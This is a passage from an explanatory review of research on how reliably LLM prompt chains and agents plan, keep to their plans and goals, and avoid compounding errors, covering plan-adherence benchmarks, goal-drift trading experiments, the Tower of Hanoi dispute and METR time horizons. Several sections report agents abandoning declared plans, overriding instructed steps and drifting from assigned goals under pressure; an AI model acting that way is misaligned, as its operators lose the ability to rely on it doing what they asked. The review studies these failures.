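Kleidermacher and colleagues conclude that most of the variation arises in planning. That is plausible, but they measured the two stages very differently. Programs that fit the same equations to the same data should produce nearly the same numbers, even if their code differs. The overlap score also ignores the order of steps. Most importantly, the team did not carry out all 30 plans, so it is unclear whether the differences between them would have changed the conclusions.

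### What if only the wording changes?

The wording of a prompt can change between runs, especially if another call in the chain wrote it. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task and divided accuracy on the paraphrases by accuracy on the originals, capping the result at 1. Sensitivity varied considerably between models, and the latest ones generally did somewhat better. The measure covers only outcomes, and it can miss changes even in those. If a model solves tasks 1 to 8 out of ten with the original wording and tasks 3 to 10 with a paraphrase, the ratio is 1, although four of the ten results changed.

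In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) ran ten models on mathematics and HotpotQA questions and compared each run on an edited question with the run on the original. Paraphrases and synonyms changed the final answer about 20 percentage points more often than a new layout, a new sentence order or an added irrelevant sentence, even when the edits were of similar size. Ordinary variation between runs probably doesn't explain this gap, because it should affect both groups of edits about equally. Faulty paraphrases could explain part of it, since a small 3-billion-parameter model wrote them and a 7-billion-parameter model checked that the question still had the same answer.

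Zhang and Guo also compared the steps of another model, Qwen2.5-14B. When they paraphrased the prompt or substituted synonyms, the model's first action stayed the same, but from the second step its written reasoning differed more from the original than when they changed the layout. The model might have changed its plan, or it might only have repeated the new words. If a prompt uses "purchase" instead of "buy", the reasoning probably will too, even if the traveller gets the same tickets.

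Wording may matter more when the model also chooses its own goal. *Read and Ignore* (2026) gave agents open-ended prompts in public service settings and found that each model kept its general type of behaviour under every rewording. Llama-3.1-8B kept producing documents, while Qwen2.5-7B mostly reread files. But the rates of specific behaviours changed a great deal. In an education setting, Qwen responded that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original prompt, none with one rewording and all with another.

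These three studies compared outcomes, reasoning text and types of behaviour, but not the plans themselves. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) notes that most research on wording has used single-call tasks, where a misreading can't affect later steps.

For the weekend trip, a fair test would be to run the original prompts twenty times and a reworded version twenty times, and compare the tickets chosen. If 18 of the original runs and 17 of the reworded ones end with plain entry, chance easily explains the difference. If the counts are 18 and 6, the new wording has almost certainly changed the plan.

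## Does a chain carry out the plan it wrote and keep its goal?

A chain can write the same plan on every run and still not follow it. To score adherence, researchers split the plan into units, match each unit to something the chain did, and decide how to treat any change of plan.

### Scoring one weekend

Suppose the first call for the weekend trip writes a plan with five steps: book the bed, reserve the boat, buy a plain castle ticket, buy food for Sunday, and board the boat at two o'clock. The later calls book the bed, buy the castle ticket and then reserve the boat, but never buy the food. The last call checks the plan against the request, points out that the boat leaves at ten, and corrects the boarding time. The run contains one reordering, one omission and one justified revision.

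Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, combine three fractions into a single score. For a plan with $m$ units, it is

$$S = \left(\frac{c}{m}\cdot\frac{o}{m}\cdot\frac{m}{m+x}\right)^{1/3}$$

where $c$ is the number of units the chain carried out, $o$ is the largest number of them that it carried out in the planned order, and $x$ is the number of kinds of action that were not in the plan.

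| Plan used for scoring | Carried out | In order | Outside the plan | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original, with the boat at two | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 | 0.58 |
| The revised one, with the boat at ten | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 | 0.78 |

It seems fair to treat an announced revision as the new plan, since the correction saved the boat trip. A careful scorer would also check whether each revision had a good reason, because otherwise a chain could get a perfect score by announcing a new plan before every step.

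A chain can get a perfect score for following its plan and still fail the trip. If the plan had included the guided tour, a chain that followed it exactly couldn't have afforded the boat. A chain that bought the plain ticket instead without saying so, and otherwise kept to the plan, would have scored 0.81 and caught the boat.

### What agents do with their own plans

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of whether models follow plans they wrote themselves. It tested three openly available models from 2026 on programming, website tasks, and household tasks in a text simulation. The prompts were chained, but the agents also received feedback from outside the chain.

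The model first chose one of four types of plan and wrote one for the task. A fixed plan stays the same throughout the run. A step-by-step plan can change after each result. A subgoal plan divides the task into parts and those parts into smaller ones. A search plan lists competing ways to do the whole task. The researchers then put the plan in the prompt of an ordinary agent loop, where nothing forced the model to follow it.

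A program matched the plan's steps to the agent's actions. A run passed only if every step the program could check appeared in the planned order, though other actions could come in between. The missing food alone would make the weekend trip fail this test.

| Runs that kept the planned steps in order | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (134 household tasks) | 27% | 24% | 22% |
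| Mind2Web (1,341 website tasks) | 45% | 36% | 28% |
| SWE-bench Verified (500 programming tasks) | 25% | 24% | 12% |
| WebArena (204 website tasks) | 68% | 42% | 61% |

On three of the four sets of tasks, agents usually didn't follow the steps of their written plans in order. Oota and colleagues give the rate of following them in order as 22% to 45% for those three sets, but this range leaves out Gemma's 12%. For WebArena, they give 66% to 69% in the text, which doesn't match their table.

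These percentages are rough, because it is often unclear whether an action fulfils a step. Two people judged 100 of the household runs and agreed on 71 of them. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.35. The program's kappa with each of them was about the same, at 0.31 and 0.34.

Long plans failed the test more often than short ones, but a test that requires every step to be followed would produce that pattern even if agents were equally likely to follow each step. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek followed 39% of its plans with four or five steps, which corresponds to about an 81% chance per step. At that rate, it would follow 26% of plans with six or seven steps and 15% of those with eight to ten. It actually followed 31% and 10%, so it may not have been much less likely to follow each step in longer plans. Gemma's results on the household tasks are harder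 to explain this way. It followed 50% of plans with four or five steps but only 5% of those with six or seven, compared with the 36% expected at a constant rate per step.

### Results by type of plan

Oota and colleagues also built separate software for each type of plan. For example, the software for a subgoal plan gives the model one part at a time, so it can't skip ahead. Since the order is fixed, the remaining measure is how much of the plan the agent completes. An AI judge scored this from the plan and the record of actions. If the agent explicitly revised its plan, the judge used the revised version. On the household tasks, no model judged its own runs. The ranges below cover the models tested.

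| Type of plan | Order kept in the ordinary loop, Mind2Web | Units completed with its own software, ALFWorld | Same, Mind2Web | Same, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 15–29% | 86–93% | 33–56% | 30–31% |
| Step-by-step | 51–70% | 100% | 80–96% | 100% |
| Subgoals | 15–23% | 79–85% | 31–54% | 16–27% |

The table leaves out search plans because they list alternatives. For example, an agent that finds a tomato in the fridge has no reason to follow the route that starts at the countertop.

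Step-by-step plans score highest partly because the agent may rewrite the remaining steps, which makes the plan easier to keep. Subgoal plans score lowest partly because they are long. On the programming tasks, DeepSeek's subgoal plans averaged nearly 14 units, of which it completed two. Each run was limited to 24 actions, so the agent probably left many units undone because it ran out of actions, not because it abandoned the plan. Length doesn't explain all of the differences, since in the ordinary loop on Mind2Web, DeepSeek's fixed plans were barely longer than its step-by-step plans, yet it kept the order in 29% of the fixed plans and 57% of the step-by-step ones. On the programming tasks, the fixed plans did slightly better.

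Completing more of a plan did not reliably lead to more solved tasks. On the programming tasks, DeepSeek completed every unit of its step-by-step plans and only 16% of the units in its subgoal plans, but it solved more tasks with the subgoal plans.

| Tasks solved by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | ALFWorld | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44% | 38% |
| Own plan in an ordinary loop | 48% | 36% |
| Fixed plan with its own software | 56% | 37% |
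| Step-by-step plan with its own software | 63% | 40% |
| Subgoal plan with its own software | 84% | 44% |
| Search plan with its own software | 92% | 40% |

Putting a plan in the prompt made little difference by itself. The software made a large difference on the household tasks, but closer adherence to the plan is only one possible reason. The search software tried about three plans per task, each from a fresh start, and an AI judge picked the best run. With three attempts and the same judge, the agent without a plan solved 53% of the household tasks, and at least one attempt succeeded on 60%. Extra attempts therefore explain only part of the 92%. The subgoal software also called the model more often than the ordinary loop, so more computation may have helped there too.

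The models were poor at choosing a type of plan. When Oota and colleagues shuffled a model's choices among the tasks, the expected success rate stayed about the same, so the model was not detectably matching its choices to individual tasks. Ratings of plan quality also predicted success poorly. But DeepSeek's plans for the ordinary loop averaged 2.84 out of 3, and scores bunched so close to the maximum can't separate good plans from bad ones.

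### Following a plan that someone else wrote

Liu and colleagues wrote the plan themselves, which gave them much more control over it but meant that their study tested whether agents follow instructions, not whether they can plan. They collected 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a model read files, edit code and run tests. The models were GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, which is specialized in programming. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, fix the code and check the fix.

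Besides the standard plan, the researchers used seven variants:

- no plan
- the standard plan without reproducing the bug
- the standard plan without the final check
- the standard plan with the project's existing tests run at the start and end
- the standard plan with a summary of the changes at the end
- the standard plan with the fix before the reproduction
- the standard plan repeated in the prompt every five steps

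With the standard plan, Devstral followed the four phases in order but added others. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan but often skipped phases. GPT-5 mini usually skipped the reproduction phase on easy tasks and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. Its failed runs therefore followed the plan slightly more closely than its successful ones, although the difference could be due to chance. For Devstral and R1, successful runs followed the plan significantly more closely than failed ones.

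Without a plan, the agents fell back on habits from training. Devstral still went through the four phases in most runs, and GPT-5 mini went through most of the phases. The two DeepSeek models mostly found the code and changed it without reproducing the bug beforehand or checking the fix afterward. All four solved fewer tasks than with the standard plan, but the drop was small for Devstral and GPT-5 mini, whose habits resembled the plan. So an agent that appears to follow a plan may be doing what it would have done without one.

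For Devstral and GPT-5 mini, a plan that left out a useful phase was worse than no plan. When the plan omitted bug reproduction, they reproduced bugs less consistently and solved notably fewer tasks than they did without a plan. The incomplete plan apparently discouraged a useful step that they tended to take on their own. The effect of omitting a phase varied, and DeepSeek-V3's performance fell only slightly when the plan left out the final check. R1's results are weak evidence about planning because 349 of its runs without the reproduction phase contained tool commands in the wrong format.

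Agents also overrode some instructions. When the plan called for fixing the bug before reproducing it, Devstral still reproduced it first. DeepSeek-V3 went straight to the fix, as instructed, and solved 196 tasks instead of 191, but the gain disappeared when Liu and colleagues looked only at tasks whose outcome was the same in three repeated runs.

Repeating the plan every five steps helped all four models solve more tasks. It also made DeepSeek-V3 follow the plan more closely, while the other three followed it about as closely as before. The reminders probably help because error messages and file contents otherwise draw the model's attention away from a plan stated only once at the start. A prompt chain can give the same kind of reminder by copying the plan into every prompt, as the second and third prompts in the weekend trip example do.

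Both this study and the one by Oota and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, which has known faults. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions, and leading models had seen some of the benchmark's tasks in training. Faulty tests lower the success rate under every plan. Memorized tasks are a bigger problem for studying adherence, because a model that remembers the fix can skip the steps that lead to it and still succeed. Liu and colleagues suspect that agents remembered the fix in some runs without a plan, where they fixed bugs that they had failed to fix under the standard plan. They repeated the experiment on SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks are harder and less likely to appear in training data, and adherence fell by 13% on average. That comparison used only 31 tasks, and their greater difficulty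 may explain the drop just as well as reduced memorization does.

### Running a business for a simulated year

An agent can abandon its plan and still pursue its goal, for example by switching to a cheaper supplier it has found. It can also stop pursuing the goal. In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), a model runs a simulated vending machine business. Each task is very simple, but performance often deteriorated over a long run. According to The Decoder's *As a virtual vending machine manager, AI swings from business smarts to paranoia*, agents sometimes did better than humans and sometimes spiralled into conspiracy theories.

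Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the second version, which lasts a full simulated year and includes suppliers who try to exploit the agent. The main score averages five runs, so a model that does well four times and collapses once can score the same as one that is mediocre every time.

Later tests extend the idea to larger businesses. *MerchantBench* has agents choose, list and price products in an online shop, where feedback on some decisions arrives much later than on others. It defines long-term coherence as preserving purposeful behaviour over a long run while adapting to new evidence. Profit measures this poorly, because an agent can lose money by forgetting its goal or by pursuing it with bad prices. *AutoVend* (2026), which covers several vending sites, makes a similar point about final results, so it also tracks separate parts of the operation over time.

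### What makes an agent leave its goal?

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, designed a test in which every purchase shows which goal the agent is following. A model manages a fund, with instructions either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. No stock serves both goals. The model then receives news and emails that favour the other goal but never directly tell it to change. The researchers compared its purchases with those from a run without such pressure:

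$$D = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

Here $\phi_b$ is the share of the available money that went into the right stocks in the undisturbed run, and $\phi_e$ is the share under pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the drift is 0.2.

The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all from 2024. When the instructions said only that the goal was profit, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. When they added that profit was the sole goal and that the model should ignore emissions, drift nearly disappeared.

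Even that wording was not enough when the model had to pursue profit first, as a temporary step towards reducing emissions, and then notice when to switch back. Only Sonnet stayed close to its original goal, even after 64 trading quarters. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16. The models were more likely to leave old holdings unsold than to buy more of the wrong stocks. At the end of the runs with both a switch and pressure, the models were asked for their goal. Sonnet never gave the wrong one, but GPT-4o mini did in most runs.

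To find out why models drifted from their goal, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with meaningless text of the same length. Drift was mostly much lower, so distance from the original instruction wasn't the main cause. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the model's replies with random strings. Drift rose as the number of these replies grew, which suggests that models copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour even when it makes no sense. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

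### Do newer models recover?

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the trading test on newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They scored the fund's current holdings instead of all its purchases, so a model that went back to the right stocks could return to a drift score of zero. When given strongly worded instructions, the newer models showed practically no drift over 30 steps of pressure.

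These models did much worse when they took over from a weaker model. Menon and colleagues gave them the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 steps, then let them continue for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini without extended reasoning kept drifting. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude seemed to recognize the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently. When the inherited run also included a temporary goal that lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. Most of the others spent new money correctly but kept the old stocks, much like the 2024 models.

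These results suggest that if a chain uses a cheap model for its first calls and a stronger one for the rest, the stronger model may continue a mistake it would not have made itself. Clearer instructions may help in some cases. GPT-5 mini recovered fully only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks the fund already held, so some of its apparent drift may have been a misunderstanding.

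A model's record of its earlier steps can also keep it pursuing an old goal. After models had spent 15 steps maximizing profit, researchers rewrote the original instructions to call for lower emissions. Qwen and Claude without extended reasoning consistently kept maximizing profit, while Claude with extended reasoning usually switched. The researchers did not announce the change, so a model that continued may have missed it or trusted its record over the rewritten instructions.

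The researchers ran ten trials of each trading experiment and tested no models from 2026. They also ran five trials of each experiment in a hospital simulation, where most models recovered more easily. There, the agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. It received messages urging it to treat the sickest first, and critical patients could die waiting. A model that let a dying uninsured patient go first counted as drifting. Menon and colleagues list the models' own values among the possible reasons for the different results.

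## How does success fall as a chain gets longer?

A two-week trip takes more steps to plan and book than a weekend, and each step is another chance to go wrong. Suppose a chain gets each step right with probability $p$, regardless of what happened before, and never repairs a mistake. The chance of an error-free run of $n$ steps is then

$$P(n) = p \times p \times \dots \times p = p^n$$

The horizon length $H_s$ is the number of steps at which this chance falls to a chosen level $s$. Setting $p^n = s$ and taking logarithms gives $n \ln p = \ln s$, so

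$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Steps until the chance of an error-free run falls to 90% | Steps until it falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 5 | 34 |
| 99% | 10 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 105 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 1,054 | 6,931 |

When $p$ is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. A model that improves from 98% to 99% on a short test gains only one percentage point there, but it can complete chains about twice as long with the same chance of success. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that slow progress on short tests can therefore hide fast progress on long tasks.

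### Do errors have to compound?

Yann LeCun used similar reasoning in 2023 on a lecture slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Autoregressive models generate each token from the ones before it. LeCun argued that if each token has some chance of leading away from the right answer, and the model cannot recover, a long answer will almost certainly fail. Lawsen (2025) illustrates this kind of argument in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* before rejecting it. If a model gets each token right 99.99% of the time, it writes 10,000 tokens without error in fewer than 37% of attempts. At 99.9% per token, it does so in fewer than 0.005%.

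A wrong token often does no harm, though, and a model can sometimes correct itself. Suppose a run that is on track goes wrong with probability $e$ at each step, and a run that has gone wrong recovers with probability $r$. In the long run, the chance of being on track settles at

$$\frac{r}{r+e}$$

With $e$ at 1% and $r$ at 10%, that is 91%, however long the run. Long runs are still rarely error-free, but they can end well despite errors. Recovery only helps with mistakes that the model can notice and undo. A later call can correct a wrong total in the trip budget, but it may not be able to get a refund for the guided tour.

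The steps may not be independent either. Suppose a chain never makes an error on half of its tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the other half. Its average accuracy per step is 99%, and it would complete 693 steps without an error on about half of its tasks. A chain that got 99% of steps right on every task would do so only about 0.1% of the time. Repeated runs of programming agents showed a similar split.

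Accuracy can also fall during a run, which makes long runs less successful than the formula predicts from the first step.

### A running sum with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning, so any failure would be one of execution. The opening prompt gives the model a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. Each later prompt contains one word, and the model must look up its number and add it to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the right answers are 88 and then 57. The prompts are chained because the model's earlier answers stay in the context. The researchers supply the plan by choosing the words and their order.

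The main test used Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first word. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would leave half the runs error-free at that point, so accuracy must have fallen from its almost perfect start.

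The researchers also scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong. Accuracy on this measure fell over the course of a run. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task demanded no extra knowledge. The models could look up words or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly over long runs when they did only one, but they had difficulty keeping the total up to date while also looking up words.

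The decline has two likely causes. A long context may make the task harder whatever it contains, or the model may be self-conditioning, which means making more errors when its own earlier errors are in the context. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. A drop in accuracy with no errors in the context would show an effect of length, and a further drop as the share of errors rose, with length unchanged, would show self-conditioning.

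Both effects appeared, but larger models overcame only the effect of length. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record had no errors, but they still got worse when it contained errors. The scoring probably doesn't explain this decline, although it would have penalized a model for replacing a false total with the true one. Without written reasoning, even Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably handle more than six words at once, so they could hardly have recalculated the total from a hundred.

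Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text will tend to follow a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. The trading experiments by Arike and colleagues, in which models seemed to copy the pattern of their own earlier replies, fit this explanation.

With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models no longer self-conditioned, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Training that rewards correct answers may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. The software also removed their earlier reasoning from the record, and their new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. The models presumably recalculated the total from the words, which were all still in the context. They could not do this in a chain that passes on only the latest total.

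Other remedies were less reliable. Gemma 3 models still self-conditioned when told to write out their steps. Instructions to recheck the total helped Gemma at first, but the checks soon filled the context, and the Qwen reasoning models sometimes made new mistakes while checking. Deleting older turns helped, but only because the latest total contained everything the next step needed. In the weekend trip example, deleting the opening request could remove information about the boat that later steps need.

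The paper's best-known numbers come from a different test, in which the model received many words at once and had to give their sum in a single answer. Sinha and colleagues searched for the longest list that each model could sum correctly at least 80% of the time.

| Reasoning model, 2025 | Longest list in one call |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 steps |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 steps |
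| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 steps |

Under the simple model, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps, and Claude's to one in 2,000. We can't infer from either figure how long a chain of separate calls would last. Addition doesn't have to be done in order, so a future model might learn to shorten the work. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to do in parallel. Reasoning again made a large difference, and models without it couldn't multiply even two matrices.

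The running sum doesn't require a choice like the one between the castle tickets. A chain that makes its own plan succeeds with a probability of roughly $q \times p^n$, where $q$ is the chance that the plan is sound. With $q$ at 70% and $p$ at 99.9%, a chain of 100 steps succeeds 63% of the time, and most failures come from bad plans. At 1,000 steps, it succeeds 26% of the time, and most failures come from execution. In practice $q$ probably falls too, since longer tasks tend to need more complicated plans. A curve of success against length can't show whether a drop comes from planning or execution.

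### Do failures on long puzzles show poor planning?

That problem is central to a dispute over a paper from Apple. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and o3-mini, on puzzles of increasing size. The models had to find the moves themselves and list them all in a single answer, so there was no chain of prompts. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves.

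Accuracy fell to almost zero at around eight or nine disks. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve planning problems.

Part of this sudden collapse comes from errors compounding over more moves. R1 solved 18.2% of the puzzles with eight disks, which take 255 moves. A constant accuracy of 99.3% per move would produce that result, and would give 43% with seven disks, 3% with nine and 0.1% with ten. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so success can vanish within a few disks even if the model's accuracy per move stays the same.

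Sinha and colleagues interpret the failures as poor execution, because the models start correctly and often continue for dozens of moves. Apple's own experiments give this some support. When Shojaee and colleagues put an algorithm for the puzzle in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. The algorithm should have helped if the models had been unable to find a plan. But the Hanoi algorithm is so well known that the models probably knew it already. The Checkers Jumping experiment is weaker evidence, because its algorithm was a general search procedure that tried moves and backtracked, so the model still had to work out which moves led to the goal.

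Some errors don't fit a constant accuracy per move well. Claude sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. With a constant error rate, the first error would tend to come at about the same point in both puzzles, though that point would also vary a lot from run to run. If the difference is real, the size of the puzzle affects even the early moves, which random slips in execution alone wouldn't explain.

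Lawsen blames the test, arguing in a reply written largely by Claude Opus that the models knew the solution but cut their answers short. He now estimates that a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks, and concedes that the collapse came well before that. He still argues that models stop early because they expect the list to be too long. That may explain some incomplete answers, but not wrong moves partway through a list.

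Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. Their programs were usually correct, though he ran only a few trials. This is good evidence that the models had learned the algorithm but much weaker evidence of planning, since the program is a standard exercise that a model could have memorized.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, used a prompt chain to test whether the output limit explained the failures. Each call asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only the next few moves, and the next call continued from the resulting position. Success still fell sharply at about eight disks, so long outputs can't have been the whole problem. But the chain may have added a new difficulty, because a call that begins in the middle of the puzzle has to work out how far the solution has progressed, whereas a single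 answer can follow the algorithm from the start.

Two copies of the model that took turns and shared a memory began to struggle at only four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal. This looks more like a failure to keep to a plan than to carry out individual moves.

Lawsen's strongest objection is that Shojaee and colleagues counted unsolvable River Crossing puzzles as failures. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another pair's agent unless their own agent is present. If the boat holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. But Claude also failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. In one published attempt with only two pairs, its trouble was checking the rules rather than the length of the puzzle. It rejected legal positions three times, then submitted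 a solution that broke the rules.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions of the puzzle, and Gemini succeeded with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four. Solving it with 100 pairs takes nearly 200 moves, but they repeat a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one comes back. Gemini had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work. As in Blocksworld, the number of moves predicted difficulty poorly.

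For the Tower of Hanoi, poor execution is the best-supported explanation, although the looping models suggest that models can also lose a plan during a chain. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview among others, also links collapse on this puzzle to losing track of the position. A clearer test would record each chosen move and the position the model predicts will result, as *LEAD* does, to separate bad choices from mistakes in updating the position.

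### Is there a built-in limit?

Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, argues that long reasoning must eventually fail even when there is nothing to choose. He defines a "decision advantage" $\rho$, which measures how well an ideal observer could tell the right conclusion from the wrong one by looking at the model's current state. It is 1 if the observer is always right and 0 if the observer can only guess. If each step preserves at most a fraction $\eta$ of the difference between the two cases, with $\eta$ below 1, then after $L$ steps

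$$\rho(L) \le \rho_0\,\eta^L, \qquad L^* = \frac{\ln(\rho_0/\tau)}{-\ln\eta}$$

Here $\rho_0$ is the starting advantage, $\tau$ is the lowest acceptable advantage, and $L^*$ is the length beyond which the advantage must fall below $\tau$. If $\eta$ is 0.99, the starting advantage is 1 and the threshold is 0.5, then $L^*$ is 69 steps. This is the same calculation as before, with information retained per step in place of accuracy per step.

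The mathematics is sound, but the limit depends on the loss at each step, which Liao assumes and does not derive. One of his four premises for this assumption is that a model's internal state can hold only a limited amount of information. That is true of the hidden states at any one token, but the model can also reread its context. If the context keeps the whole prompt and only adds new text, an ideal observer could still recover all the information in it, so $\eta$ would be 1 and the limit would disappear. A real model may fail to use some of that information, but the information is not lost. The assumption is more plausible for a chain that passes on only part of its text.

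Liao also assumes that every step adds noise. Even if it does, the noise need not build up, because a slight change in the scores rarely changes the chosen token unless two tokens are almost tied. He also rules out backtracking, so his argument doesn't cover reasoning models that notice and correct their mistakes. His last premise, that nothing outside the model fully removes the uncertainty, does fit a plain unsupervised chain.

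The experiments don't establish the missing assumption. Two are simulations without a language model. In one, the agent has to guess a single correct sequence of actions, and in the other, Liao programmed the agent to step backwards with a set probability. In the third, Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o move through rooms in a text game. An agent with regular resets and a rule against repeating moves within a segment explored more and backtracked less. That rule alone could explain much of the improvement.

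The software also stored the model's answer for each room and set of available actions and reused it, so an agent that returned to a room could repeat the same choice forever, even if no noise had built up. Sinha's results make a fixed limit for all models unlikely, since reasoning raised the number of steps a model could complete from a handful to hundreds or more.

### Being right once and staying right

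Even without a fixed limit, a model that is accurate on single steps may still fail on a long chain. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) joins school mathematics problems so that each answer supplies a number for the next. In one example, a babysitter earns \$10 for 50 minutes of work at \$12 an hour. A wallet costs ten times that amount, and after savings and gifts its buyer still needs \$5. That 5 becomes the number of pages in a letter that someone sends to two friends twice a week, so the final answer is 1,040 pages a year.

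The researchers fixed the order of the problems and put them all in one prompt. The model had to plan only the steps within each problem. They distinguish $p$, the chance of solving a single problem, from $\sigma_j$, the extra reliability needed to carry results correctly into position $j$. If $s_j$ is the chance that everything is right up to that point, then

$$s_j = p\,\sigma_j\,s_{j-1}$$

When every $\sigma_j$ is 1, this reduces to $p^n$.

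Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct solved 82.79% of single problems. If errors were independent, it would solve 68.54% of two-problem chains and 56.75% of three-problem chains, but it solved only 35.06% and 20.07%. The implied values of $\sigma$ for positions two to five are about 0.51, 0.69, 0.40 and 0.64. Joining problems clearly made them harder, but these values don't show reliability falling steadily with position. Some of the added difficulty may come from the extra calculations that link the problems, such as multiplying the first answer by ten.

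Motwani and colleagues then trained the model by rewarding only correct final answers. They began with single problems and added one to the chain at each stage, up to five.

| Accuracy | One problem | Two | Three | Five | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Trained only on single problems | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Trained only on five | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
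| Trained on one, then two, up to five | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 9.8% | 2.2% |

Better accuracy on single problems explains very little of the improvement on chains of two, since $0.86^2$ is only about 8% higher than $0.828^2$. Most of the gain must come from $\sigma_2$, which rose from 0.51 to 0.79. Starting the training with chains of five didn't work, probably because the model was right too rarely to learn, as with the longer star graphs. Even after gradual training, the model failed on more than 90% of chains of five. The model was small and predates the leading reasoning models of 2025, so these percentages are a poor guide to current models.

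### Hours of human work

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, not by its number of steps. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In March, METR published a correction in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

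Growth in the horizon has also sped up. Sinha and colleagues cite METR's 2025 estimate that the horizon doubled every seven months. METR's January table gives a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter horizon, at which models succeed 80% of the time.

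A 50% horizon is a lenient standard for a chain that nobody checks. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would succeed 90% of the time only on tasks that take about two and a half hours or less.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time, so METR needs enough tasks that are long enough for the model to fail. A model that completes nearly every task in the set could have a horizon of 20 hours or 60. METR also described its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust, and it doesn't appear to have published a horizon for Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

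None of these figures measures planning depth. A person may spend hours on a task because it involves a lot of reading or typing, even if no step depends on looking far ahead. METR's agents also get feedback from tools, unlike a plain prompt chain.

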